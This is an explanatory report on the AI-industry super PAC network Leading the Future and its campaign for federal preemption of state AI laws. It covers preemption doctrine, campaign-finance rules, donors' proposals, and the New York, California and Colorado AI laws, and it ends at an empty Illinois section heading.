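# Leading the Future and the campaign for federal preemption of state AI laws

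## Background: federal preemption and the super PAC that seeks it

Leading the Future is a network of American political groups that spends money on elections and advertising to win a single national set of rules for artificial intelligence (AI). Investors and executives in the AI industry supply most of its money, and in January 2026 the network said it had raised a total of $125 million, according to the news site NOTUS. Several states already have AI laws, and others are considering them. For the national rules to be the only ones, federal law would have to displace those state laws, which is called federal preemption.

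### How federal law displaces state law

Congress's power to preempt state law comes from the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds the judges of every state to it, even when state law conflicts with it. Congress uses the power often. *Federal Preemption*, a Congressional Research Service primer (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), lists drugs, banking, air transport, car safety and tobacco among the industries that preemptive statutes shape.

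Preemption is express when the text of a federal statute or regulation bars state law on some subject. How much state law it bars depends on the wording. The Supreme Court generally reads a bar on state "requirements" to include the common law, the judge-made rules under which an injured person can sue for damages. But the Federal Boat Safety Act bars any state "law or regulation" that differs from the federal one, and in 2002 the Court read that phrase to mean only the rules that legislatures and agencies enact. People hurt in boating accidents could still sue the manufacturer. A word or two in a preemption clause for AI could likewise determine whether people harmed by an AI product keep their right to sue under state law.

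Preemption can also be implied, when a court infers from a federal law's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law, even though the law doesn't say so. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest in it so dominant, that no room remains for state regulation, as with nuclear safety and the registration of foreign nationals. Conflict preemption applies when nobody could obey both the state and federal laws at once, or when the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. The Court has read impossibility broadly, finding it even where a company could have avoided the conflict by taking its product off the market.

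A statute with a narrow preemption clause can therefore displace more state law than the clause covers. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court held that the preemption clause in the federal car safety statute did not reach a lawsuit under state common law, but that federal law preempted the lawsuit anyway, by implication. One doctrine favors the states. Under the presumption against preemption, judges assume that Congress did not mean to override the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless Congress made that purpose clear. Adkins and colleagues report that the Court has applied the presumption inconsistently, and that lower courts have disagreed since 2016 about whether it applies to express preemption clauses.

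### Ceilings, floors and moratoria

The most important feature of a preemptive law, for a company or a state legislature, is usually whether it sets a ceiling or a floor. A federal ceiling bars states from setting stricter rules. The Federal Meat Inspection Act, for example, forbids state requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones. California imposed extra rules on slaughterhouses, and in 2012 the Supreme Court held that the Act preempted them, even though slaughterhouses could comply with both sets.

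A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states add to it. Federal gift card law, for example, displaces state rules on expiry dates and fees only where they are inconsistent with the federal rules, and a state rule that gives consumers more protection does not count as inconsistent. A state can therefore ban expiry dates altogether.

The sentence that protects stricter gift-card laws is a savings clause, a provision that shields some category of state law from preemption. Other savings clauses preserve a person's right to sue a company that has complied with the federal standard. A drafter can combine a ceiling with savings clauses to preempt most state rules on a subject while sparing a chosen few. It is harder to predict how well the spared laws would survive in court, because decisions on savings clauses are fairly sparse and depend on the exact wording of each statute. In *Geier*, the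 Court found implied preemption despite a savings clause.

Preemption can also be temporary. A sunset clause ends a provision on a set date unless Congress renews it, so states can regulate again once a preemption clause with a sunset expires. In the debate over AI, a moratorium is a ban on states making or enforcing AI laws for a set number of years, whether or not a federal rule replaces those laws. Without a federal rule, companies have no AI-specific duties from either level of government during the ban, though general laws, such as those against fraud, may still apply. Efforts in Congress to limit state AI laws failed twice in 2025.

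A moratorium with no federal standard behind it also raises a constitutional question. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Supreme Court held that Congress may regulate private people and firms but may not order state legislatures not to pass laws. To be constitutional, a moratorium would probably have to give AI companies a federal right to operate free of certain state rules. The Court read the statute that deregulated the airlines that way, and that statute also bars state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

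### Who can preempt

Congress can preempt state law by passing a statute. A federal agency can also do so through its regulations, but only with power that Congress has given it. The Supreme Court made this limit explicit in *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), where it refused to let the Federal Communications Commission override state rules on how telephone companies depreciate their equipment.

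An executive order alone cannot preempt state AI laws. The Supremacy Clause covers the Constitution, treaties and the laws of the United States, and an executive order is none of these. An order has legal force only so far as the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to issue it. The closest test was *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum directing state courts to review the cases of certain Mexican nationals in line with a ruling of the International Court of Justice. The Supreme Court held that the memorandum did not override Texas's limits on repeated petitions by prisoners. An executive order also cannot change a federal statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *The State of Campaign Finance Policy* (2025) notes in discussing two orders from early 2025 that touch on election law.

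An executive order can direct officials who work for the president to sue a state or write a regulation under an existing statute. In either case, the state law stands until a judge sets it aside on some ground other than the order itself. So anyone who wants durable preemption of state AI laws needs votes in Congress, which depend on who wins elections.

### Leading the Future and its model

The network launched in late August 2025. The launch announcement, available as Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), reports initial commitments of more than $100 million. It lists as supporters the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz; Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, and his wife Anna; the investors Joe Lonsdale of 8VC and Ron Conway of SV Angel; and Perplexity, an AI search company. OpenAI itself is not on the list. The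 organizers planned to start in New York, California, Illinois and Ohio and expand nationally in 2026.

Two political strategists run the network, one who has worked for Republicans and one who has worked for Democrats. Zac Moffatt founded Targeted Victory, a consulting firm whose clients include the main Republican committees, and was a digital director for Mitt Romney's campaign. Josh Vlasto was press secretary to Democratic Senator Chuck Schumer and chief of staff to New York Governor Andrew Cuomo.

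Vlasto has also worked as spokesman and media strategist for Fairshake, the super PAC through which the cryptocurrency industry spent heavily on the 2024 elections. Andreessen Horowitz was among its largest donors. According to Fortune (2025), Leading the Future hoped to repeat Fairshake's success. In 2024, Fairshake helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of crypto, and spent $10 million against Katie Porter, who lost the California Senate primary to Adam Schiff. Fairshake's money may not have decided either race, since Donald Trump carried Ohio by about 11 points on the day Brown lost, and Porter faced a better-funded opponent. But such spending can get other legislators' attention even without proof that it swung a race.

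*The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), a critical study by the Campaign Legal Center, also describes the AI donors as closely following the crypto industry's example. The center wants to end unlimited election spending.

Like Fairshake, the network supports candidates in both parties through separate groups. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page that tracks the network's filings, describes its structure. Leading the Future, the lead super PAC, takes in most of the reported money and passes some of it on. Think Big spends on Democratic candidates and American Mission on Republican ones. Voters in a Democratic primary therefore see advertisements from a group focused on Democrats, but the same few donors also fund the Republican advertisements. Building the Future, which was added later, supports candidates who favor data centers, the large computing sites that run AI. It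 did not begin advertising until mid-October 2026.

The fifth group, Build American AI, is a nonprofit that runs advertisements about policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported in October that the group would spend at least $10 million by spring 2026 to promote federal rules over state ones, and that it seemed ready to target politicians who wanted to regulate AI at the state level. The launch announcement had also assigned the network's nonprofit side other work, such as developing policy and scoring legislators on their votes.

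### What the groups may do and what they must disclose

The network uses two legal forms because the law allows each to do different things. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. It usually makes independent expenditures, which urge a vote for or against a candidate without coordination with any campaign.

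Super PACs grew out of two court decisions in 2010. In *Citizens United v. FEC*, the Supreme Court held that corporations may spend unlimited amounts on independent expenditures. In *SpeechNow.org v. FEC*, a federal appeals court held that individuals may give unlimited amounts to committees that make only such expenditures. That summer, the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which administers federal campaign finance law, applied both rulings in *AO 2010-11* (2010), an advisory opinion for a committee named Commonsense Ten. The FEC concluded that individuals, corporations, unions and other political committees could give unlimited amounts to a committee that makes only independent expenditures. By contrast, an individual may give a candidate's campaign no more than $3,500 per election in the 2026 cycle.

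A super PAC may not pay for an advertisement coordinated with a campaign. Under the three-part test in the FEC's workshop handout *Independent Expenditures & Pre-Election Communications* (2024), an advertisement counts as coordinated only if someone other than the campaign or its party pays for it, its content meets one of several standards, and the two sides have dealt with each other in one of several specified ways. An advertisement meets the content standard if, for example, it names a House or Senate candidate to that candidate's voters within 90 days of the election. The dealings that count include a request from the campaign and the use of a shared consultant, but only if the consultant passes along the campaign's plans.

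Super PACs must itemize their spending in reports to the FEC and identify everyone who gives them more than $200. They must report independent expenditures within 48 hours once the total reaches $10,000. Shortly before an election, the threshold drops to $1,000 and the deadline to 24 hours. These rules cover federal elections, while each state's own law governs races for state office. Major enforcement decisions at the FEC require four votes, but the commission lost its quorum at the end of April 2025 and still had only three members in late July, a month before Leading the Future launched.

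Build American AI is organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which covers "social welfare" organizations. Chung (2025) explains in *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* that such a group may lobby without limit, as long as the lobbying serves its tax-exempt purpose. It may also campaign for or against candidates if this is not its primary activity. No fixed percentage defines "primary". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) weighs the facts of each case, and Congress has for years barred it from spending money on clearer rules.

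A 501(c)(4) group files an annual return with the IRS, but the public version generally omits donors' names, which is why critics call spending by these groups "dark money". According to NOTUS, a nonprofit's advertisement can name a candidate and praise or attack that candidate's record on AI, and if it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group has to file only its annual return. However, the group must also report to the FEC when it spends $10,000 or more on broadcast advertisements that name a federal candidate within 30 days of a primary or 60 days of a general election. That report has to name donors only if they gave money for that purpose.

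Public filings will therefore show who gave to Leading the Future, but very likely not who gave to Build American AI. A nonprofit can also give to a super PAC, which then reports the nonprofit as its donor, and the people who funded the nonprofit may remain undisclosed. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Super PACs in Federal Elections* that the original source of a super PAC's money does not always become public.

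### The rival network

Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded a rival network, Public First, in 2025 to back candidates in both parties who support AI regulation and to oppose preemption of state AI laws. Its structure is similar, with a 501(c)(4) group, Public First Action, tied to three super PACs, and it also takes money from the AI industry. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action received $20 million from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI. Anthropic later said the group could not use the gift for election advertisements.

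## What the group says it wants

In the release announcing Leading the Future on August 25, 2025, which Georgia CEO reprinted, the organizers promised "a clear, high-level policy agenda" for both Washington and the states, meant to keep the United States ahead in AI. They said they would oppose policies that "stifle innovation, enable China to gain global AI superiority" or keep people from AI's benefits, as well as the supporters of such policies. The release did not mention federal preemption or use the terms "patchwork" or "national framework".

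*OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million Silicon Valley push* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, Fortune, 2025) quotes a statement that the group's two leaders, Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, gave to the Wall Street Journal. They accused "a vast force" of trying to slow AI down and "erect a patchwork of regulation". In this debate, a patchwork means differing state AI laws that apply to the same company. The usual proposed remedy is a single federal law, but Vlasto and Moffatt did not propose one in that statement.

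### The request for one national approach

By October 2025, Axios had reported the plans for Build American AI, which included the group's proposed remedy. Moffatt and Vlasto said they would also challenge "misinformation being spread by ideological groups".

The $10 million advertising campaign began on November 24. The plan combined television, digital and social media advertising with 10,000 calls to lawmakers' offices in the first week. According to CNBC's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing 'uniform' national policy*, the group said it wanted Congress to write a national AI policy that would override the patchwork of state laws, which amounts to preemption. This is the plainest of the group's main public statements about its aim, although the wording is CNBC's paraphrase. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, spoke more softly of public demand for "a uniform national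 approach to AI".

Leamer had been at the White House six days earlier to discuss, in his words, "the need for a national AI framework". On the same day, President Trump called for one federal standard in place of 50 state regimes. Republicans in Congress were then looking for a must-pass bill to which they could attach limits on state AI laws, so the campaign supported an effort already under way.

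Moffatt and Vlasto returned to the themes of the launch on January 30, 2026, when the network announced its fundraising total. They told NOTUS that leadership in AI would define "economic growth, national security, and America's role in the global economy", and that lawmakers could not afford to be "distracted by demagoguery". They did not mention state laws or national rules, though the super PAC had earlier promised to support candidates of either party who were committed to a "national regulatory framework for AI".

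Vlasto returned to the framework in a July 2026 interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026), saying that the group wanted a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" and wanted it urgently because people were adopting the technology so fast. Vlasto also denied that the group opposed state laws, and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for the largest AI companies, in the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed.

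That denial is compatible with wanting preemption, because a group can support a state law as the best rule available today and still want Congress to replace it later. Vlasto's answer means the group doesn't oppose every state AI law, but it leaves open whether the federal framework the group wants would override the RAISE Act.

### What the framework would contain

The group's public statements do not settle that question. The launch release assigned policy development to the network's nonprofit side. Fifteen months later, the network does not appear to have published a bill, model statute or policy paper of its own setting out what the federal rules should contain.

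The words "uniform" and "consistent" suggest that the group wants a federal ceiling, because under a floor a company could still face different rules in different places. "Framework for regulation" suggests at least some federal duties. But the group has not explained what those duties would be, whether people harmed by an AI product could still sue under state law, or whether it would accept a moratorium without a federal standard.

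### What the donors have proposed

Some of the network's donors have been much more specific, but their papers do not commit the group. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) backs the network as a firm, while OpenAI is connected to it only through its president, Greg Brockman.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that both companies supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in 2025. The House passed it as part of a large budget bill, but it died in the Senate. Joe Lonsdale, another donor, argued for Senator Ted Cruz's version. His *Why Congress Should Protect AI Startups* presented the choice as between a patchwork of state laws and "a coherent national standard", but the provision would have held back state laws without writing federal AI rules to replace them.

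The firm a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argued that the federal government should make the laws on the "design, construction, and performance" of AI models. The firm has since published a fuller nine-part plan, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, which divides the work between Congress and the states. Congress would regulate how companies develop models, since models cross state lines. States would keep their power to punish harmful uses under their own criminal and civil law, including laws on consumer protection, civil rights and children's safety, and state courts would still hear injury claims. In preemption law, this is a federal ceiling on the regulation of model development, with savings clauses for other state laws.

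How much regulation would remain depends on what the federal law required. For developers of base models, the general-purpose models on which other products run, a16z suggests a short label listing the model's developer, release date, training data period, purpose, supported languages and terms of use. Less powerful models would be exempt. A federal technical office could test models for dangerous abilities, such as help with chemical or biological attacks. Services would have to get parental consent for children under 13 and offer parental controls for teenagers. The roadmap does not propose that developers publish safety plans or report serious incidents, which are the core of the state laws in California and New York. Because those laws govern developers, a16z's split between federal and state authority would probably place them on the federal side, and a much lighter federal rule would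 replace them.

OpenAI's position has moved further. In March 2025 it asked the Trump administration for protection from state laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to the submission quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI proposed liability protections for developers that voluntarily let a federal body review their models, including "preemption from state based regulations that focus on frontier model security". (Frontier models are the most capable general ones.) Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the incentive: "you don't have to go through the state stuff". OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, which the National Law Review later highlighted, that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

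By June 2026 OpenAI had dropped the voluntary part. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) called for a federal law that would require risk evaluations, published safety frameworks, annual independent audits and incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and penalize companies that fail to comply. The most capable models would also have to undergo a federal evaluation before release, once the responsible agency had the staff for it. The agency could recommend changes but could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. With these measures in place, OpenAI said, Congress should "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other subjects, such as youth protection and electricity policy.

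OpenAI offers these duties as an extension of state laws. It calls the approach "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws first and Congress then adopts the common model. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) praised the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as steps toward a "de facto national standard" but still called a federal framework essential. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* describes reverse federalism as a backup plan, adopted while the industry's push for friendly federal legislation was "foundering".

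Some observers found it odd that OpenAI was courting state legislatures while its president helped fund a campaign to override them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argues that the two positions "stop contradicting each other" once one considers the company's request for mandatory federal rules, because the constant is "who holds the pen". This is an inference about motive, and OpenAI's proposals would also fit a sincere wish for one demanding standard. But it does explain how the company, and perhaps the group, could support both state laws and preemption.

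The two proposals also show how vague the phrase "national framework" is. A federal law could call for a short label from developers or require yearly audits, and either would be national and consistent, so Leading the Future could endorse either one without contradicting what it has said.

### The dispute over the phrase

NOTUS calls "national regulatory framework" an industry euphemism for blocking states from enforcing their AI laws. Considerable evidence supports this. Some of the group's donors backed the 2025 moratorium, so they were willing to stop state laws before any federal ones existed, and the group's November campaign coincided with a new attempt to do so. The group could have answered the charge by publishing the duties it would accept.

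But it would be wrong to say that a national framework could contain nothing else. OpenAI's blueprint and a16z's roadmap would both place duties on developers, and the blueprint's are heavier. Even the group's opponents accept a federal standard in principle. Brad Carson, who leads the rival Public First network, told CNBC that if Washington produced a comprehensive approach, preemption would be "a natural part of our constitutional order". On the day the $10 million campaign began, Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember whom the group chose as its first target, agreed that there should eventually be a federal standard. He objected to stopping the states "before the feds have solved the problem".

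The main disagreement is about the content and timing of federal rules. Carson and Bores want federal protections to come before preemption, or at least at the same time. Ted Lieu, a Democratic representative from California, described preemption without such protections as "preempting with nothing" and said that both parties disapproved of it. Leading the Future has not publicly committed to making protections a condition of preemption. Vlasto's phrase "framework for regulation" suggests some support for that condition, but the group could easily set aside a phrase from an interview if Congress were about to pass a moratorium on state laws with no federal protections.

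### Is preemption the central goal?

The group's critics disagree about how much of its purpose is preemption. Sacha Haworth, who directs the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group critical of large technology companies, said in April 2026 that passing preemption and banning protective state laws was the "sole mission" of Leading the Future and similar super PACs. The Tech Oversight Project (2026) also reported that Leading the Future had moved $3 million to a new committee, American Mission Florida, which the watchdog expected to spend in the race for governor. That fits badly with the claim about passing preemption, since a governor has no vote on it. But governors can sign or veto state AI laws, so the spending would make sense for a group that wanted fewer of those laws, with or without help from Congress.

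Others describe that wider aim. In *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) recall Hashim's assessment at the launch that the group meant to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians to discourage AI regulation". *Bleeding the Future*, QuitGPT's website for a campaign asking politicians to refuse the group's money, gives the goal as destroying AI regulation "by any means" and lists a ban on state laws as one item among several. QuitGPT's version is an opponent's slogan, and the group's support for the signed RAISE Act counts against it. Hashim's is more plausible because it matches the launch release, in which the organizers promised to fight efforts that were "unduly constraining or delaying AI development" and did not distinguish between federal and state rules. A strict federal law would not serve this aim, even if it were uniform, but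 a weak one that displaced strong state laws would.

The group most often mentions competition with China and economic growth as its aims. Both are in its launch release, and the group cited growth and national security again in January 2026. According to an encyclopedia entry on the network, a May 2026 Wired investigation found that Build American AI was paying TikTok and Instagram influencers $5,000 per video to present Chinese AI as a national security threat. In its statements, the group gives these aims as reasons for a policy, and the only change in AI regulation it has repeatedly asked for is a set of national rules. It is therefore fair to call preemption the central request in its regulatory agenda.

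The group's statements show that from November 2025 it was openly asking Congress to override state AI laws. They don't show that preemption matters most to the people who run or fund the network. Those people choose public messages to persuade, and "beat China" may persuade voters more easily than a call to override state laws. For the same reason, the group's silence about state laws in January 2026 is weak evidence that it had lost interest in them. Which state laws it fought and where it spent its money are better evidence of how much preemption mattered compared with its other aims.

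Data centers are the clearest case of a separate goal. On August 31, 2026, the nonprofit Build American AI announced a campaign of several million dollars to defend their construction, beginning in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. At the same time, it launched Building the Future, the network's super PAC for data centers. The nonprofit had about $50 million in hand, according to *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (Curi, 2026).

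On data centers, the group has not objected to a patchwork of state policies. It held up Colorado, Georgia and Texas as models, though they have taken different approaches. Colorado's governor has been enthusiastic about data centers, and Georgia gives them tax exemptions. Texas Governor Greg Abbott has told companies to pay for their own infrastructure and has paused new grid approvals until an audit is done. Build American AI endorsed Abbott's principle that companies should pay for what they consume, and it plans to expand the campaign as state legislatures draft their bills for 2027.

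## Which state laws the group opposed and which it accepted

The best evidence of how Leading the Future treats state AI laws comes from New York. In November 2025 the group attacked the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, but by July 2026 it said it supported the law. In between, Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature rewrote much of the text. The group does not appear to have taken a public position on the comparable laws in California and Illinois, though OpenAI, whose president is one of the group's largest donors, has been active on both.

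### The RAISE Act as the legislature passed it

State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, both Democrats, sponsored the RAISE Act, and both houses passed it in June 2025. It applied to developers of frontier models. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the bill originally covered a model if training it took more than 10^26 computational operations and the computing cost more than $100 million.

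*Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, by Andrews, compares the two versions and lists the main duties. A developer had to adopt a safety and security protocol before releasing a model and give the protocol to the authorities. It also had to review its safety measures every year and report safety incidents to the government within 72 hours. The state attorney general could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones.

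Besides requiring planning and disclosure, the bill would have prevented companies from releasing unsafe models, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins*. A developer could therefore have published and followed a careful safety plan and still broken the law by releasing an unsafe model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) says the legislature's version also required independent audits, but neither Andrews nor City & State mentions audits among the provisions that the negotiators removed.

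Leading the Future came out against the bill in mid-November 2025, before Hochul had decided whether to sign it, and named Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. In a statement to CNBC that Newsio (2025) reposted, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto called the bill a clear example of "patchwork, uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that would help China win the race for AI leadership. They asked instead for "one clear and consistent national regulatory framework". Common Dreams reported that the group also accused Bores of pushing "ideological and politically motivated legislation" that would "handcuff" the American AI industry.

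These complaints about state regulation, bureaucracy and competition with China were broad, and would have applied about equally well to a bill with much smaller fines. According to Politico, the group also promised to "aggressively oppose policymakers and candidates in states across the country" who, in its view, played political games with American leadership in AI.

### The version that will take effect

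Hochul took nearly all the time the law allowed before acting on the bill. She first offered the sponsors a complete rewrite, nearly identical in wording to California's SB 53, a frontier safety law that Governor Gavin Newsom had signed in September. Technology lobbyists had pressed for changes in that direction. They argued that state bills should be uniform to give companies certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*. The talks stalled at first, but the legislators eventually won some additions to the California text.

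Hochul signed the legislature's original text of the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it early in the new year. The statute as enacted in December still had the old cost threshold, according to National Law Review. In a memorandum issued with her signature, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the bill as drafted would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". Legislators introduced the amendments on January 6, 2026, the second chamber passed them on March 11, and Hochul signed them on March 27, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* by the law firm Wiley. As of early December 2026, no company had to comply with the law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

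The amendments cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They also removed the ban on releasing unsafe models. Developers must still publish safety plans, but they no longer have to do so before release.

The final law also changed which companies are covered. Its heaviest duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which meet the same test of computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. City & State reports that the sponsors wanted to keep the old cost test because it would have covered companies that raise enormous sums from investors but sell little, as well as Chinese developers, which generally have lower revenue. Smaller frontier developers still have some duties, including incident reporting.

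New York's law remains stricter than California's in several ways. A developer has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. It must report when it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even without confirmation. The legislature's version would also have required a report when a company believed a threat was imminent. Safety plans must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each risk. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) says the subjects of these plans include testing models for catastrophic risks, using outside evaluators and protecting models from theft. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, will enforce the law, write regulations and publish an annual report.

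Both sides could call this a success. The sponsors' bill had been much stricter than the final law, and the governor had replaced most of its text with that of California's SB 53. But Gounardes said New York had passed the strongest AI safety law in the country despite attempts by "tech and venture capital" to write their own, and Bores said the sponsors had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

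It is hard to establish how much Leading the Future contributed to the rewriting. The Tech Oversight Project (2025) described the group's campaign against Bores as part of an industry crusade against the act and claimed the signing as a victory over super PACs. Its release also dates the group's launch to September 2024, almost a year too early. Axios and the bill's sponsors attribute the pressure for changes to technology lobbyists and venture capitalists, without naming the group. The group's threat against Bores came about a month before the signing and may have given the lobbyists more leverage, but Hochul could have wanted a California-style law anyway.

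### Why the group changed its position

CNBC paraphrased Vlasto's statement of support for the final law and attributed that support to Hochul's changes, which had weakened the reporting requirements and penalties and brought the law closer to California's. According to CNBC, the group still opposed Bores because he had wanted a stricter law.

That explanation fits the group's original complaint about a patchwork of state laws. Once New York had adopted most of California's definitions and duties, a developer could prepare much of the same material for both states. When the governor signed the act, Andrews wrote that the alignment might ease some of the burden that companies attributed to differing laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it on those grounds. OpenAI's Chris Lehane called the combination of the two states "a big step in the right direction", though he still preferred a federal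 standard.

The group probably also accepted the law because it had become less strict. If different state rules had been its only concern, it would have had reason to keep opposing New York's shorter reporting deadline, separate regulator and higher fines for repeat violations. It accepted all of these after negotiators removed the bar on unsafe releases and most of the potential penalties. The revenue threshold also suits venture capital investors, who supply much of the network's money, because a young company can spend heavily on computing for years before its revenue reaches $500 million. The group has not publicly explained which changes persuaded it, so this is an inference from the donors' business.

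The endorsement also has a more political explanation. By July 2026 the bill was already law, so the group had little to lose by endorsing it, and doing so helped to answer the charge that it opposed all regulation. The wider politics had also changed since the group attacked the bill. According to Politico, the Trump administration had become more interested in regulating frontier models, and OpenAI had begun to support stronger state safety laws. On the night of the New York primary in June, the group issued a statement that did not name Bores but stressed its support for "strong and smart guardrails".

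The group opposed some supporters of the original bill more forcefully than others. It spent about $8 million against Bores, who lost to Assemblymember Micah Lasher, a co-sponsor of the RAISE Act. Lasher, unlike Bores, also supports a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who was about to join OpenAI, wrote after the primary that it was not "crazy to argue" that Leading the Future should have backed Bores. Targeting Bores makes most sense as a warning to legislators who lead the writing of strict AI bills, and little sense as a way to keep supporters of the RAISE Act out of Congress.

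### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

The text that New York borrowed was a milder successor to California's SB 1047, which would have required outside audits, made developers liable for some harms and obliged them to keep the technical ability to shut down their models. Technology companies opposed the bill, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Leading the Future did not yet exist. But in November 2025, according to the report Newsio reposted, the group insisted that the RAISE Act threatened the same chilling effect on the industry that critics had seen in SB 1047. This implies that it would have opposed the California bill too.

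SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) summarizes its duties. Every large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do when a model crosses a danger threshold. The developer must also consider whether a model could escape its control. If an incident is about to kill or badly hurt someone, the developer has 24 hours to report it. The law also protects whistleblowers and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation.

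SB 53 differs most clearly from SB 1047 on shutdown. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an amended draft of SB 53 required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model in a critical incident, but did not require them to be able to do so. That draft still included annual third-party audits. The blogger nomadsvagabonds, who regretted the changes, reported in *The Safe Harbor Trap* that the Assembly Appropriations Committee then removed the audits, which would not have begun until 2030, and raised the threshold for coverage from $100 million to $500 million. The final law therefore omitted some of the provisions developers had most reason to oppose.

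Leading the Future does not appear to have taken a public position on California's SB 53, although California was one of the four states where the organizers planned to begin. Newsom signed the law about a month after the group launched. The group came closest to taking a position when it accepted the RAISE Act after New York adopted the Californian text. Vlasto and Moffatt said at the launch that they wanted "sensible guardrails" and not deregulation, The Decoder reported, but they did not say whether SB 53 qualified.

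OpenAI did lobby on the bill. On August 11, 2025, Lehane (2025) asked Newsom in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* to let companies meet state requirements through federal and international safety frameworks. A company that had signed an agreement with a federal testing body might then have had little more to do to comply in California. The blogger nomadsvagabonds objected that this would replace an enforceable state law with weaker commitments.

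A year later, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the request followed incidents at the company that showed how capable its AI had become at hacking. Eighteen days before the request, the chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, had demanded that AI companies be forced to disclose hacks by their agents, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI's request does not show that Leading the Future also changed its position. Brad Carson of the rival Public First network said in June 2026 that OpenAI had been distancing itself from the group.

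### Colorado's AI Act and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that help make important decisions about people. The laws in California and New York instead cover the companies that train the most powerful models and the disasters those models might cause. Colorado's act required businesses that built or used high-risk systems to take reasonable care, and it also required annual impact assessments, as ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains.

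The act never took effect. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 30, 2026. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the state from enforcing it, and the US Justice Department joined the case against the state. The state attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and a court blocked it within days, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a pro-business, free-market group.

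On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a narrower law, SB 26-189, to replace it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers and requires transparency, documentation and certain consumer rights. It drops the duty of care and the annual assessments. Only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it.

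Both the industry and some of the first law's supporters had criticized it heavily. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original "was pretty aggressive" and that he had perhaps been a little ahead of his time. Legislators had been trying to revise it since Polis signed it, more than a year before Leading the Future existed.

It is unclear whether the group took a side on either law. xAI, which brought the lawsuit, was not among the supporters the group named at its launch. Build American AI's praise for Colorado in August 2026 was about data centers, so it does not show approval of the new AI law.

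### Illinois: a liability shield and an audit law

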